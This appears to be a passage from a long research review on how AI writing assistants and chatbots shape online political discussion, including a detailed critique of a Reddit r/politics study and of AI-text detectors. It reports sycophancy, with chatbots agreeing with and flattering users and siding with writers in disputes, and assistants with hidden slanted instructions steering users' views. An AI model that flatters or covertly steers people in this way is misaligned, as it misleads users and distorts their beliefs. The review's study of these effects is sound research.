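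If Törnberg is right that camps dislike each other more when they differ in everything from religion to humour, this levelling could reduce that dislike in a divided group, because posts that all seem to come from the same educated, agreeable person give readers fewer differences to notice. But readers would still see each person's position, and if mild supporters sound as sure as committed ones, fewer people in the thread would appear to be in the middle.

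### Three attempts to keep the position where it was

Röttger and colleagues first tried to warn the writers. They recruited 669 new people, most of whom had to acknowledge a pop-up notice before editing the AI paragraph and again before choosing between it and their own. Depending on the group, the notice said that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme and less open to change, that it tends to make writing clearer and more relevant, or both. No version of the notice reliably changed how often people edited the AI paragraph or preferred it to their own.

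The researchers next tried instructing the model, in a further study in which 769 writers supplied bullet points and 2,543 readers rated the results. Without any remedy, AI made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme, a larger effect than in the main study, which had mixed bullet points with fuller inputs. The researchers then added 113 words to the prompt that described the problem and asked the model not to distort the writer's position. The effect was still 6.2 points, and the reduction was small enough that it could easily be due to chance.

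In another experiment, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026, *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*) gave nine models similar instructions to preserve the voice and meaning of the posts they improved, but the edits still tilted the positions the posts expressed.

The British team reduced the distortion from 7.4 points to 3.4 by generating ten AI drafts and choosing among them. They used the ratings from the main study to train two reward models, which predict how people will judge a text. One used the writer's bullet points to predict how extreme the writer's own paragraph would have seemed. The other predicted how extreme each AI draft would seem. The system then showed the writer the draft whose predicted score was closest to that of their own paragraph, with a heavier penalty for overshooting that score than for falling short of it.

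Writers liked the results less, and the share who preferred the AI paragraph to their own fell from 59% to 49%. The chosen drafts also lost about 27% of the gain in both confidence and clarity, which writers had welcomed. This happened because paragraphs that seemed more extreme to readers also tended to seem more confident (a correlation of 0.60) and clearer (0.52). The researchers conclude that developers have little commercial reason to fix the problem. A forum that offers its own writing tool might still want to fix it, if it cares more about its discussions than about how much members like the tool.

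### Trust and persuasion

In two follow-up experiments with 8,798 new readers, the changes in impression were accompanied by changes in readers' behaviour. In one, 802 people read paragraphs from the main study and received 20p for each. They could give any part of the 20p to the author, knowing that the amount would triple and that the author could send some back. They gave 1.56p more to AI-assisted writers than to unaided ones.

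In the other experiment, 7,996 people rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after reading a paragraph about it. AI-assisted paragraphs moved them 1.41 points further towards the author's position than human-written ones did.

Both advantages were largest where AI had changed readers' impressions the most. For the 200 pairs of paragraphs with the largest changes, the gains were 2.49p and 2.87 points. For the 200 pairs with the smallest, the first gain was 0.58p and the second was undetectable. Röttger and colleagues take this to mean that distortion produces the extra trust and persuasion. Their design does not quite establish this, because AI changed impressions most when the writer's own paragraph was weak, so some of the contrast may be between weak and strong originals. Their measure of distortion also averages all twenty attributes, including clarity and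 informativeness, so it can't show that the persuasion comes from sounding more extreme.

The effect on polarisation depends on who is reading. In a like-minded group, more persuasive posts should speed up the drift towards the extreme, though this effect may be limited if everyone's AI draft offers the same reasons. In a mixed group, more persuasive posts could sway people on opposing sides and bring them closer together. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat and Naaman, 2026) notes that writing with AI may also change the writer's own opinion.

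### From one paragraph to a whole group

The readers in these experiments judged single paragraphs by strangers and never replied, so any claim about a group is an inference. For example, suppose that without AI assistance readers would place one camp at 30 and the other at 70 on a scale from 0 to 100, and that assistance makes each look 4.5 points more extreme. The apparent gap grows from 40 points to 49, although nobody has changed their mind. This calculation treats one point of extremity as one point of position, which is only roughly right.

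It is harder to tell how people come to feel about opponents who seem firmer but calmer. Skytte (2020), in *Dimensions of Elite Partisan Polarization*, noted a similar problem in research on politicians, where it was unclear whether the harm came from parties moving apart or from their disrespectful language. AI assistance moves people's stated positions further apart but makes their language more respectful.

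People probably feel colder towards opponents whose views seem further from their own. Partisans already overestimate how extreme ordinary voters on the other side are, and part of their dislike comes from that mistake. *Beyond Observational Relationships* (Gidron et al., 2025) found in an experiment across ten Western countries that bringing policy disputes to mind caused affective polarisation. In the chatbot experiment by Kim and colleagues, people whose partner from the other party agreed with them judged that party to be 11.3 points closer to their own position, and felt warmer towards it. An opponent who seems more extreme than expected would presumably have the reverse effect.

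The calmer tone works against this, but the effect depends on which side becomes calmer. In experiments with partisan television, incivility from the other party's channel increased polarisation, while incivility from the viewer's own side reduced it. Politer opponents should therefore make people feel warmer towards the other side, but politer allies give them one less reason to be embarrassed by their own side. These effects could cancel out, leaving the gap between people's feelings towards the two sides unchanged.

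Some evidence also suggests that courtesy alone does little to improve feelings towards the other side once people notice the disagreement. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants who talked with a civil but disagreeing chatbot from the other party felt 2.3 points warmer towards that party than those who talked with an agreeable chatbot from their own. The difference disappeared among participants who correctly identified the chatbot's position. On this evidence, a forum full of AI-assisted posts would probably have fewer insults but look more divided, and its members would probably feel no warmer, and perhaps slightly colder, towards the other side.

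Much also depends on whether members suspect AI. The British readers had no reason to suspect it, but forum members often will. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), a study with 261 participants, found that telling readers about AI involvement generally made authors seem less trustworthy, caring, competent and likeable. The effect was strongest in personal and social writing, and weaker among readers who knew more about AI. Together with the smart-reply results, this suggests that a friendly message may do little for its sender, or even hurt how they are seen, if it looks AI-written.

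The only study to follow AI-edited posts through a large network is a simulation by Tsirtsis and colleagues. They first measured how models shift posts, and found that many edits lean in the same direction whichever side the writer is on. Edited posts tended to favour gun control and oppose atheism, for instance. Such edits would make supporters of gun control sound firmer and opponents sound milder, rather than making both sides sound more extreme.

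The researchers then simulated a network of about 80,000 Twitter accounts. Each simulated user is drawn towards both their original opinion and the posts of the people they follow. AI edits some of those posts at every step, adding the small tilt each time. In a simplified version in which everyone uses AI and is equally stubborn, the tilt grows by a factor of (1 − *λ*) / (*λ* + (1 − *λ*)(1 − *m*)), where *λ* is the weight that people put on their original opinion and *m* is the share of a writer's opinion that survives an edit. With *λ* = 0.2 and *m* = 0.9, the factor is 0.8 / 0.28, or nearly 3. In the full simulation on abortion, where 60% of users edited with AI, the average opinion shifted by up to 8.9 times the initial tilt.

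These multiples depend on the assumption that people always move towards what they read. In Bail's Twitter experiment, the Republicans who followed a liberal account moved away from its views, which the simulated users cannot do. The simulation also doesn't model users' feelings about each other, so it can show how edited posts might shift a network's average opinion, but not whether its members come to dislike one another.

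## How AI-assisted replies changed political discussion on Reddit

To look for effects of AI assistance, Wang and colleagues compared comments on r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum, from before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They report that the two political camps' expressed positions moved apart while their language became more civil, and attribute the first change to sycophancy in AI-assisted replies. The published figures are much stronger evidence for the fall in hostility than for the growing distance between positions, and it is not clear that AI caused either change.

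### Why chatbots tend to agree

Sycophancy is the tendency of an LLM to agree with whatever view a user gives it. *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers* (Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues, 2024) tested five chatbots on 333 opinions from tweets about subjects such as abortion, atheism and climate change, reworded as plain statements. On average the chatbots agreed about three times as often as they disagreed, with ratios ranging from 1.6 to 6.2.

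Developers produce this tendency unintentionally. They first train a model to continue text, then adjust it using people's judgements, a step called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to score answers in a way that predicts the raters' choices, and developers adjust the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers more often. If raters even slightly prefer answers that agree with the person asking, the chatbot picks up that preference through the scores.

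*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows how training can amplify a small bias towards agreement. In the usual model, the chance that raters prefer one answer to another is 1 / (1 + e^−*d*), where *d* is the difference between the two scores. If raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time, its score must be higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. Training then multiplies the odds of the agreeing answer by e^(0.41*β*), where *β* is how hard the developer optimises. A chatbot that agreed half the time before training will agree 60% of the time if *β* is 1, and 88% of the time if *β* is 5.

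They also tested real reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, answers that went along with the mistake scored higher on average than answers that corrected it. When the researchers generated many answers and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement with the user rose on those questions and fell on the others. Raters may find agreement more supportive, or they may share the user's mistake.

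This bias favours the person asking rather than any political party, so the same chatbot can encourage both sides of a dispute. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* notes that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users excessively.

### What the r/politics study measured

Wang and colleagues collected comments from September 2022 to the end of February 2023, three months on either side of ChatGPT's release. Because political talk changes with the seasons, they also collected comments from the same six months a year earlier. They left out automated accounts and anyone who had not commented between June and the start of December 2021. This left 6,882,091 posts and comments by 334,002 authors.

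Each comment received a slant score based on phrases that each party favoured in Congress in 2021. Users were classed as liberal-leaning or conservative-leaning by the average score of their comments between 1 June and 1 December 2021.

The study then used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the earlier year from the change in the later one:

effect = (winter 2022–23 − autumn 2022) − (winter 2021–22 − autumn 2021)

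For example, suppose the average slant of liberal-leaning authors went from −0.020 to −0.024 around the release, and from −0.020 to −0.021 a year earlier. The effect would be −0.004 − (−0.001) = −0.003, a shift in the liberal direction.

In practice, the researchers estimated the effect from all the comments at once with this equation:

slant = *β*₀ + *β*₁ · After + *β*₂ · Treated + *β*₃ · (After × Treated) + *γ* + *ε*

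"After" is 1 for comments posted after 30 November in either year and 0 for the rest. "Treated" is 1 for comments from 2022–23 and 0 for those from 2021–22. *γ* is a separate constant for each author, so the equation compares people with themselves, and *ε* is the part of the score that the other terms don't explain. The effect of interest is *β*₃.

| Measure | Liberal-leaning authors | Conservative-leaning authors | Standard deviation of all comments |
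|---|---|---|---|
| Slant (−1 to 1) | −0.0030 | +0.0026 | 0.035 |
| Hostility (similarity to the word "hate") | −0.0039 | −0.0043 | 0.121 |
| Toxicity score (0 to 1) | −0.0022 | −0.0017 | 0.325 |

Both political camps appeared to become more extreme, and both became slightly less hostile. Slant changed by about a twelfth of a standard deviation, hostility by about a thirtieth, and toxicity by less than a hundredth. The toxicity results are also only weakly distinguishable from chance.

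Wang and colleagues make the shifts sound larger by describing them in ranks. They calculate that a change of 0.003 would move a typical partisan comment into the most extreme 30% for its side. At least half of all comments score about zero for slant, so a very small change in score moves a comment past many others. Toxicity scores also cluster near zero, with a median of 0.003 and an average of 0.173. A reader would not notice either shift in a single comment.

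Wang and colleagues also compared the most active tenth of commenters with everyone else, whom they called "inactive". Inactive commenters moved outwards about four times as far as active ones (0.0082 against 0.0022 among liberals). They also appeared to write longer and more predictable comments after ChatGPT's release, which the researchers took as a sign that they were using it. Hostility fell more among active commenters, by 0.004 to 0.005, than among inactive ones, by less than 0.002.

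### Why replies might follow the post they answer

To explain the growing distance, Wang and colleagues examined who replied to whom. They ran every comment through an AI-text detector and classified the 30% with the lowest "human" scores as AI-assisted. They compared each commenter's replies after the release with that commenter's average slant in the three months before it.

Replies in the AI-assisted group leaned further towards the politics of the post they answered than other replies did. In this group, liberals' replies were more liberal than their usual comments when they answered other liberals, and more conservative when they answered conservatives. AI assistance would therefore reinforce agreement within each side and soften disagreement between them. Wang and colleagues argue that the reinforcement outweighs the softening because people mostly reply to their own side.

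The balance between the two effects depends on how many replies stay within a camp. If each AI-assisted reply moves 0.01 towards the post above it and 70 of every 100 replies stay within a camp, the average reply moves 0.004 outwards. If only 50 do, the two effects cancel out. Wang and colleagues support their claim that most replies stay within a camp with research on clustering elsewhere on social media, but Gianmarco De Francisci Morales and colleagues found the reverse on r/politics during the 2016 election.

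Ordinary sycophancy also doesn't quite predict this pattern, because a stranger wrote the post, not the chatbot's user. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) tested seven models on mistaken claims and found that sycophancy was 13.6% higher on average when the claims were introduced with "I believe" than with "they believe". *BASIL* (2025) likewise found that a user's own stated belief shifted models' judgements far more than a third party's. A conservative who asks for help answering a liberal post should therefore usually get a conservative reply. The pattern Wang and colleagues describe seems more likely when people paste in a post and ask for a reply without saying what they think.

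Shared vocabulary may be a simpler explanation. Comments in the AI-assisted group were longer than the rest, and the slant score counts phrases. Someone who writes a long reply to a post about "gas prices", a phrase on the Republican list, will probably repeat it and score as more conservative, whatever their views. A short reply may contain no listed phrase and score zero. If long, predictable replies also matched the post's slant in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, AI cannot be the reason. The published comparison covers only replies written after ChatGPT's release.

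### A flaw in the comparison between years

Readers can calculate the four averages behind the main result from the published regression coefficients. This table sets each camp's average slant in autumn 2021 to zero.

| Period | Liberal-leaning authors | Conservative-leaning authors |
|---|---|---|
| September to November 2021 | 0 | 0 |
| December 2021 to February 2022 | +0.0029 | −0.0029 |
| September to November 2022 | +0.0043 | −0.0020 |
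| December 2022 to February 2023 | +0.0042 | −0.0023 |

Liberal-leaning and conservative-leaning authors moved little after ChatGPT came out. Liberal-leaning authors shifted by 0.0001, and conservative-leaning authors shifted by 0.0003 towards the centre. A year earlier, both groups had moved much further, by 0.0029 towards the centre. Nearly all of the reported polarisation comes from subtracting that earlier convergence. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured a departure from the previous year's pattern, not an absolute divergence.

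The study's method of sorting people into camps probably created the convergence. It labelled them using their comments from June to 1 December 2021, a window that includes that autumn. Someone with no particular leaning might have written three comments that autumn, one of which happened to mention "gun violence", a phrase on the Democratic list. The study would label this person liberal-leaning, and by construction their comments from that window would average out as liberal. Over the following winter, their average would drift back towards zero. This effect, called regression to the mean, would make both camps appear to converge as soon as the window closed, even if nobody had changed.

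Several details fit this explanation. The labelling window closed one day after the study's cut-off date, so the artefact would appear as a sudden break just when ChatGPT's effect should begin. It would be larger for people who comment rarely, because a few comments give a less reliable average, and for people with extreme scores. Wang and colleagues found both patterns. After the release itself, the average slant of inactive liberals moved only 0.0002, towards the centre.

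The signs of AI use among inactive authors have the same weakness. Their comments did not get noticeably longer after the release, and the detector rated them as slightly more human than before. The apparent change again comes from the earlier year. The labelling may have caused this too, because a person who comments rarely can only get a partisan label by using a listed phrase, and long comments are more likely to contain one.

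Wang and colleagues tried to rule out other explanations by repeating their analysis as if ChatGPT had arrived on other dates. A date with no real event should give an effect near zero. When they moved the date back a year, the camps appeared to converge by 0.0033 and 0.0030, about as much as they had diverged in the main result. When they moved it back six months, the camps appeared to converge by 0.0036 and 0.0020. Using the date of the midterm elections, 8 November 2022, gave shifts of less than 0.001. They concluded that no earlier trend towards polarisation could explain their finding.

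These tests rule out a steady trend, but regression to the mean would produce all three results. Moving the date back a year puts the labelling window in the "before" part of the treated year, and moving it back six months puts the window in the "after" part of the comparison year. Both changes produce convergence. In the midterm test, both parts of the comparison year fall inside the window, so the artefact almost disappears. Labelling authors only from comments posted before September 2021 would show whether any polarisation remains.

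*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) found that posts in communities where people ask questions out of curiosity fell by 18.3% relative to hobby communities after ChatGPT's release, but had already been falling at about that rate for years. When the analysis was repeated as if ChatGPT had been released on each of 66 earlier dates, the average fall was about the same. The 18.3% fall is therefore not good evidence that people were taking their questions to a chatbot instead.

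The slant score also has problems. Wang and colleagues compared it with seven classifiers that other researchers had trained to recognise political leaning, and none explained more than 0.1% of the variation in it. The score also classifies 61% of the comments by partisan authors as conservative, which is hard to reconcile with the forum's reputation for leaning left. "Money laundering" and "national security" are on the Republican list, but liberals probably often use them on a forum where much of the discussion criticises Donald Trump.

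Wang and colleagues also say plainly that their data cannot show whether anyone's beliefs changed.

### How AI-text detectors work and fail

The explanation based on replies depends on knowing which comments had AI help, and detectors are poor at this for short comments. Most use a language model to estimate how likely each word was, given the words before it, because LLMs tend to choose likely words more often than people do. Fast-DetectGPT, a widely used detector, takes the likelihood of the actual words, subtracts the average likelihood of words the model would predict in their place, and divides by the usual spread of those likelihoods. A high result suggests that a machine wrote the text.

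Ibrahim and Zaki tested this detector on Reddit text. They took 300 real posts from before ChatGPT and had four LLMs write a matching post or reply for each one. The scores here are the chance that a detector rates a random AI text as more likely to be AI-written than a random human one, so 0.5 is guessing. On posts, the detector scored between 0.88 and 0.97, depending on the LLM. On replies, it scored 0.79 for GPT-4o and between 0.55 and 0.66 for the three others, not far from guessing. A second detector, Binoculars, did better on replies by GPT-4o (0.94) and Claude Sonnet 4 (0.85) but not by the other two models.

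The team did not score any text shorter than 200 characters, or roughly 35 words. The median comment in the r/politics sample has 21 words.

Even a good detector can mislead when AI text is rare. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 comments are AI-written, and a detector catches 16 of them but also wrongly flags 2% of the other 980. More than half of the roughly 36 flagged comments will be human. Earlier research that Ibrahim and Zaki cite also found that detectors flag non-native writers of English too often. Ibrahim and Zaki compare a group's average score with its average from before ChatGPT, rather than labelling individual texts. This cancels out any error that stays constant.

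Wang and colleagues used a detector that OpenAI had released in 2019, three years before ChatGPT. On average, it gave comments a 28.6% probability of being human-written, although nine of the twelve months in the sample came before ChatGPT. It gave a quarter of the comments a probability below 1%. One comment, which is introduced as "ChatGPT's take" on a dispute in Congress and ends by asking whether the reader would like to know anything else, received 13%. The detector therefore rated more than a quarter of the sample as more likely to be machine-written than a comment that definitely came from ChatGPT.

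The 30% cut-off also fixes the number of AI-assisted comments in advance, regardless of how many people used AI. The researchers say, as reassurance, that their results hold with a cut-off of 10% or 50%, but this may instead show that the split separates long, predictable comments from the rest. Their main findings, the changes in slant and hostility, don't depend on the cut-off, but their account of how replies follow posts does.

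### How much online discussion AI writes

Independent estimates suggest that AI wrote a very small share of political comments during the period Wang and colleagues studied. In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) applied Fast-DetectGPT to 51 Reddit communities from 2022 to 2024, counting only long comments that the detector rated as at least 99% likely to be AI-written. Discussion forums, including r/politics, had the lowest shares of any community type. The team suggests this is because people there want to express their own views.

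Their strict threshold misses a lot of AI text, and lowering it to 95% doubled the estimates. Even the strict threshold produced some false positives, including r/teenagers comments written before ChatGPT existed, which lacked punctuation and were repetitive. Another study, *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024), estimated that about 1.3% of Reddit text was AI-generated before ChatGPT's release. That was below its detector's false-positive rate, so the real share was close to zero. The share rose only modestly by July 2024.

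The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop* reports more recent figures, for April to June 2026, from Pangram, a company that sells an AI detector. The sample was about a million posts from five platforms, according to PPC Land's *LinkedIn carries 62% of flagged AI content, Pangram data shows*. 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* reports that the posts came from people who had installed Pangram's browser extension and agreed to share their data. These people probably follow different accounts from the average user. For the wider web, Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) analysed a random sample of English-language pages.

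| Text | Period | Share flagged as AI |
|---|---|---|
| Long comments on r/politics, highest month (La Cava and colleagues) | September 2023 | 1.3% |
| Replies on Reddit (The Decoder) | April to June 2026 | about 2% |
| Reddit posts of 50 to 250 words | April to June 2026 | 3% |
| Reddit posts over 250 words | April to June 2026 | 13% |
| X posts of 50 to 250 words | April to June 2026 | 9% |
| X posts over 250 words | April to June 2026 | 29% |
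| English-language webpages (Pew Research Center) | July 2026 | 10% |

The share of AI-generated content is much higher among long posts than among replies, and higher on X than on Reddit. Ibrahim and Zaki found that Reddit comments from 2024 and 2025 got almost the same detector scores as those from 2021 and 2022, although their detectors could easily miss replies by newer models. None of these estimates covers political comments of ordinary length. Pangram excluded anything under 50 words, and La Cava and colleagues anything under about 190. The estimates may also miss comments that a person wrote and an LLM only polished.

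So few AI-written comments could hardly have moved the forum's average position by themselves. If 2% of comments were AI-written, each would have to be 0.15 further out on the slant scale, or more than four standard deviations, to shift the average by 0.003. The effect might be larger now that more people use AI, but nobody appears to have repeated the analysis for a later period, another platform or another country.

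### What could have lowered hostility

The evidence for the fall in hostility is stronger, because the study did not sort authors by how hostile they were. The timing also supports it, since hostility fell by about 0.004 after ChatGPT's release but barely changed at the same point a year earlier.

AI-written comments seem to be calmer than human ones. La Cava and colleagues used a classifier to detect social signals in discussion forum comments. They found less conflict, less support for other members and less emphasis on what people had in common in AI text than in human text, but more knowledge and more appreciation. In two months of 2024, AI-written comments on r/politics also received better vote scores than human ones.

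A small number of polite AI-written comments could account for the change in toxicity. The average toxicity score was 0.173, so if AI wrote 1.2% of comments and all of them scored zero, the average would fall by about 0.002, which is the reported effect. But hostility also fell among comments that the detector classed as human, and by similar amounts whether people were replying to allies or opponents. Wang and colleagues suggest that AI-assisted comments made the whole forum more civil and that human members adapted. This is possible, since people do pick up the tone of the comments around them, but it would require about 1% of comments to change the tone of the rest within three months.

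The midterm election is a more likely cause of the fall in hostility. The three months before ChatGPT's release included the final weeks of the campaign and the vote, while autumn 2021 had no national election. Hostility that rises during a campaign and falls afterwards would produce the same pattern. This would also explain why the fall was larger among active authors, who showed the fewest signs of using AI, and why human comments also became less hostile.

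Political events can change how people write. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, studied 4.3 million conversations with chatbots and found that American users expressed more opinions, more emotion and more extreme views after the result of the 2024 presidential election became clear. Comparable conversations elsewhere did not change. The comparison is loose because those users were talking to chatbots, not to one another, and a midterm is a smaller event. Wang and colleagues tested the midterm date, but they report the results of that test for slant, not hostility.

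## How AI assistants and chatbots change the writer's own views

Experiments can show whether an AI tool has changed someone's mind, which Reddit comments cannot. The results depend mostly on whether the tool favours one opinion, agrees with the user, or challenges them.

### Assistants that favour one opinion

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to answer a post on an imitation Reddit page about whether social media is good for society. Everyone had to write at least five sentences, and a third wrote alone. The others had an assistant that ran on GPT-3, which OpenAI released before ChatGPT. Whenever they paused, it offered a continuation in grey, which they could accept word by word with the tab key or ignore. For half of these people, hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media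 is good for society, and for the other half, that it is bad.

Five hundred independent judges assessed what each sentence argued. Compared with people who wrote alone, those whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely to argue that it is good, and those whose assistant criticised it were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Laziness explains only part of this effect, since participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and the slant was still clear in posts that took four to six minutes to write.

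The assistants also shifted the writers' opinions. In a survey after the task, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The favourable assistant shifted opinions by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19. The assistants shifted the posts by about 0.5 standard deviations, so anyone reading them would have overestimated how much the writers had changed their minds.

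Few people noticed that the assistant's suggestions were slanted. Only 10% of those who already agreed with it and 30% of those who disagreed said the suggestions were unbalanced. About 20% of those who disagreed thought it had influenced their argument.

The experiment probably shows close to the largest effect one writing session can have, because the researchers gave the assistant a much stronger slant than a commercial product would have, picked a question on which few people hold fixed views, and asked for opinions minutes after the writing. The effect does not seem limited to the topic of social media, though. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues later ran autocomplete experiments on other public questions, published in 2026, and Bhat and Naaman conclude from both sets of results that opinionated models can change people's minds on a range of social issues.

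### How suggestions steer a writer

Jakesch and colleagues suspect that people's views changed partly because of the act of writing. People without a settled view may infer what they think from what they have just written. If the assistant's arguments had persuaded people, their posts should have leaned further toward its position as they read more suggestions, but the posts leaned that way from the first sentence.

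To see how this happens, Bhat and Naaman had 19 people write on the same question with a slanted assistant, then showed each a replay of the session and asked what they had been thinking. The suggestions tended to appear before the writers had worked out what to say. One participant said, "I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence."

Participants asked themselves whether they agreed with the assistant's suggestion, which is an easier test to pass than whether they would have said it themselves. They accepted well-phrased sentences that did not contradict their views, and added their own experiences to make the text personal. One participant who had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media ended up writing about its harms, because the suggestions "weren't wrong". Participants felt in control throughout because they could reject or edit anything, but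 they could not choose which ideas the assistant raised.

Two participants who disliked the assistant's slant and rejected its suggestions still wrote replies to its points, so the suggestions influenced what they wrote about. One of them said the suggestions made them want to push back. An assistant slanted against a forum member's view might therefore make that member argue harder for that view, though 19 interviews cannot show how often this happens.

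Bhat and Naaman also analysed the keystroke logs of 1,291 sessions from the earlier experiment. People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner, because they spent much of their time reading suggestions. Those with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, while those with the favourable one wrote more about connections around the world. Both groups covered a narrower range of subjects than people who wrote alone.

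### One slant for everyone, or one for each camp

Whether a slanted assistant polarises a group depends on which members get which slant. Suppose members of the invented town forum rate their support for closing the street from 0 to 100. Opponents average 30, supporters average 70, and the standard deviation is 25 points. An effect of 0.2 standard deviations, like the one Jakesch and colleagues found, is then 5 points.

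| What the assistant favours | Camp against | Camp for | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 30 | 70 | 40 |
| Closure, for every user | 35 | 75 | 40 |
| Closure, but opponents move only 2 points | 32 | 75 | 43 |
| Each user's own side | 25 | 75 | 50 |
| A compromise | 35 | 65 | 30 |

If an assistant that favours closure moves everyone in the town equally towards closure, the camps stay as far apart as before. Real people may not move equally. In the social media experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer of its suggestions. If their opinions also move less, even an assistant with the same slant for everyone widens the gap a little. An assistant that favours each user's own side widens it much more.

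An ordinary assistant is more likely to share the writer's slant than to oppose it. Jakesch and colleagues found that one hidden instruction was not enough to keep GPT-3 on its assigned side, because its suggestions followed the writer when the writer argued strongly for the other side. To keep the slant steady, they had to insert a second instruction just before the writer's latest sentence.

### Chatbots that agree with their user

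Chatbots tend to agree with their users, partly because the human ratings used to train them reward agreement. A forum member who discusses an issue with a chatbot before posting may therefore hold their original view more firmly when they join the thread.

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), Rathje, Ye and colleagues tested how agreeable chatbots affect people's views. According to the summary in Batista and Griffiths's *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), brief conversations with an agreeable chatbot left people with more extreme attitudes and more certainty about them. They also rated themselves as more intelligent, more empathetic and better than average. They thought the agreeable replies were of higher quality and were more willing to use such a chatbot again. Like-minded discussion groups have much the same effect on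 attitudes, but these people talked only to a chatbot.

Batista and Griffiths argue that an agreeable chatbot can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly. Their argument uses Bayes' rule, which gives the correct way to update a belief after seeing evidence:

P(idea | evidence) ∝ P(evidence | idea) × P(idea)

When someone sees new evidence, the new probability of an idea is proportional to its old probability times the chance of seeing that evidence if the idea were true. Suppose somebody sees the numbers 2-4-6 and thinks the hidden rule is equally likely to be "even numbers going up by two" or "even numbers". Say that 10 sets of three numbers fit the narrow rule, and 100 fit the broad one, including those 10. The person mentions the narrow rule to a chatbot, which offers 8-10-12 as another example. That set had a 1 in 10 chance of appearing under the narrow rule and a 1 in 100 chance under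 the broad one, so the odds on the narrow rule rise tenfold and the person's confidence in it goes from 50% to 91%. A second example of the same kind raises it to 99%.

The true rule is the broad one. The person calculated correctly but assumed that the chatbot had picked its examples without regard to their guess. Someone who had guessed the broad rule would get examples that fit it, and would soon be just as sure of it. Batista and Griffiths prove that the average belief in each idea, across everyone, stays the same. In this example, a crowd of undecided people would split into two confident halves, though nobody had learned anything from the chatbot about which rule was true.

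In one experiment, 557 people tried to work out the rule behind a set of three numbers, which was that all three must be even. Participants saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. A chatbot running on GPT-5.1 then showed them another set, and they guessed again, for three rounds in all.

| How the chatbot chose its examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
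|---|---|---|
| At random from sets that fit the true rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| With no special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who used ordinary GPT-5.1 did about as badly as those whose version was told to confirm their guesses. Those whose version was told to praise them did slightly better, with a success rate of 11.8%, which suggests that flattery itself matters less than which examples people see. More people dropped out of the random group than out of the others, but even if all the dropouts had failed, the group's success rate would still have been about 25%.

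Batista and Griffiths used a number puzzle, which doesn't involve political loyalties. They note that political beliefs may be harder to shift because people hold them more strongly, but that the effect might also be larger on political topics, since developers train models heavily to avoid giving offence.

### Asking a chatbot about a quarrel

When members of online groups fall out with one another, some will ask a chatbot whether their last reply went too far. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studied how chatbots respond to people describing disputes and how those responses affect them. The study gave eleven models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was at fault. Readers had blamed the writer in every post, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases.

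The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, 804 participants imagined themselves in such a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or, like the forum's voters, criticised it. In the other, 800 participants discussed a real quarrel of their own for eight rounds with either an agreeable chatbot or one that did not simply endorse them. All participants rated, from 1 to 7, how much they felt in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair things.

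People who got an agreeable chatbot reply to an imagined dispute felt 2.04 points more in the right and were 1.45 points less willing to repair it. For real quarrels, the differences were 1.04 and 0.49 points. The agreeable chatbot mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may partly explain these differences.

A later study casts some doubt on how much harm the agreement itself does. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared an agreeable chatbot with a neutral one that set out several perspectives. Among 1,099 people who discussed a conflict, those who used the agreeable chatbot did not blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The earlier experiments may have found a difference partly because people in the comparison group got a reply that made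 them think again. The studies also measured different things, since a person can blame nobody and still see no need to apologise.

The same team followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks while most of them discussed personal matters with a chatbot every other day. Those who used the agreeable chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than those who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale), although they spent no less time with other people. In a separate experiment, people who had just talked with an agreeable chatbot expected to need more effort to make a friend or relative understand them. If this carries over to online groups, members who are used to such chatbots may have less patience with people who argue back. The effects were small, and none of the conversations was designed to be about politics. The agreeable chatbot also did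 not lead people to rate themselves more favourably against the average person, unlike in the study by Rathje, Ye and colleagues.

### Chatbots that challenge their user

A chatbot may not need to disagree with people to reduce polarisation. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the chatbot that most reduced the affective gap posed as a supporter of the other party and agreed with the participant. It challenged people's picture of their opponents but not their opinion on the issue.

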